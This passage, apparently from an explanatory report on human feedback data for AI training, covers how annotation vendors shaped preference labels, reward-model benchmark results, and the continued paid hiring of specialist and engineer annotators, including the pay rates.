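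The companies that supplied the annotators may also have influenced the labels. Scale AI's annotators, who did the general, science and coding work, mostly recorded clear preferences, while Translated's annotators, who worked in other languages, more often called one reply only slightly better. The researchers suspect that Scale AI trained its annotators to be more decisive, though the requests in other languages may also have been easier, so the replies differed less.

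Preference models trained on this dataset scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two harder tests, about 10 percentage points better than earlier models. Two months later, Skywork's much smaller model scored 92.8% and 80.0%. Its dataset had about 640 times as many comparisons. The results show that a mostly automatic process guided by some careful human work can outperform a much smaller dataset that people labelled entirely. Because the datasets differed so much in size, the results don't show that Skywork's individual labels were better.

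### From crowdworkers to specialists

Human labels are most useful where the annotator knows something that the labelling model does not, and general crowdworkers are losing this advantage. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to label data in 2025, although they had some of the strongest models, and take this as a sign that specialist labels remain valuable. This is reasonable evidence, since the companies could have used their own models for much less money, but it does not show how much the specialists' labels contribute to training.

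Business Insider reported in June 2026 that about 1,000 engineers had compared pairs of code outputs for Anthropic through the data company Snorkel AI, for $280 a task. By this account, Anthropic was still paying people to choose between two model outputs four years after it published the HH dataset, now for code, which the original workers had rarely covered.

The price is far higher than before. Even if one of the new tasks contained 100 comparisons, each would pay $2.80, about six times the top rate that Anthropic's red-teamers had earned on Mechanical Turk. The engineers' hourly pay is less clear. A task would pay $140 an hour if it took two hours, but $35 an hour if it took eight.
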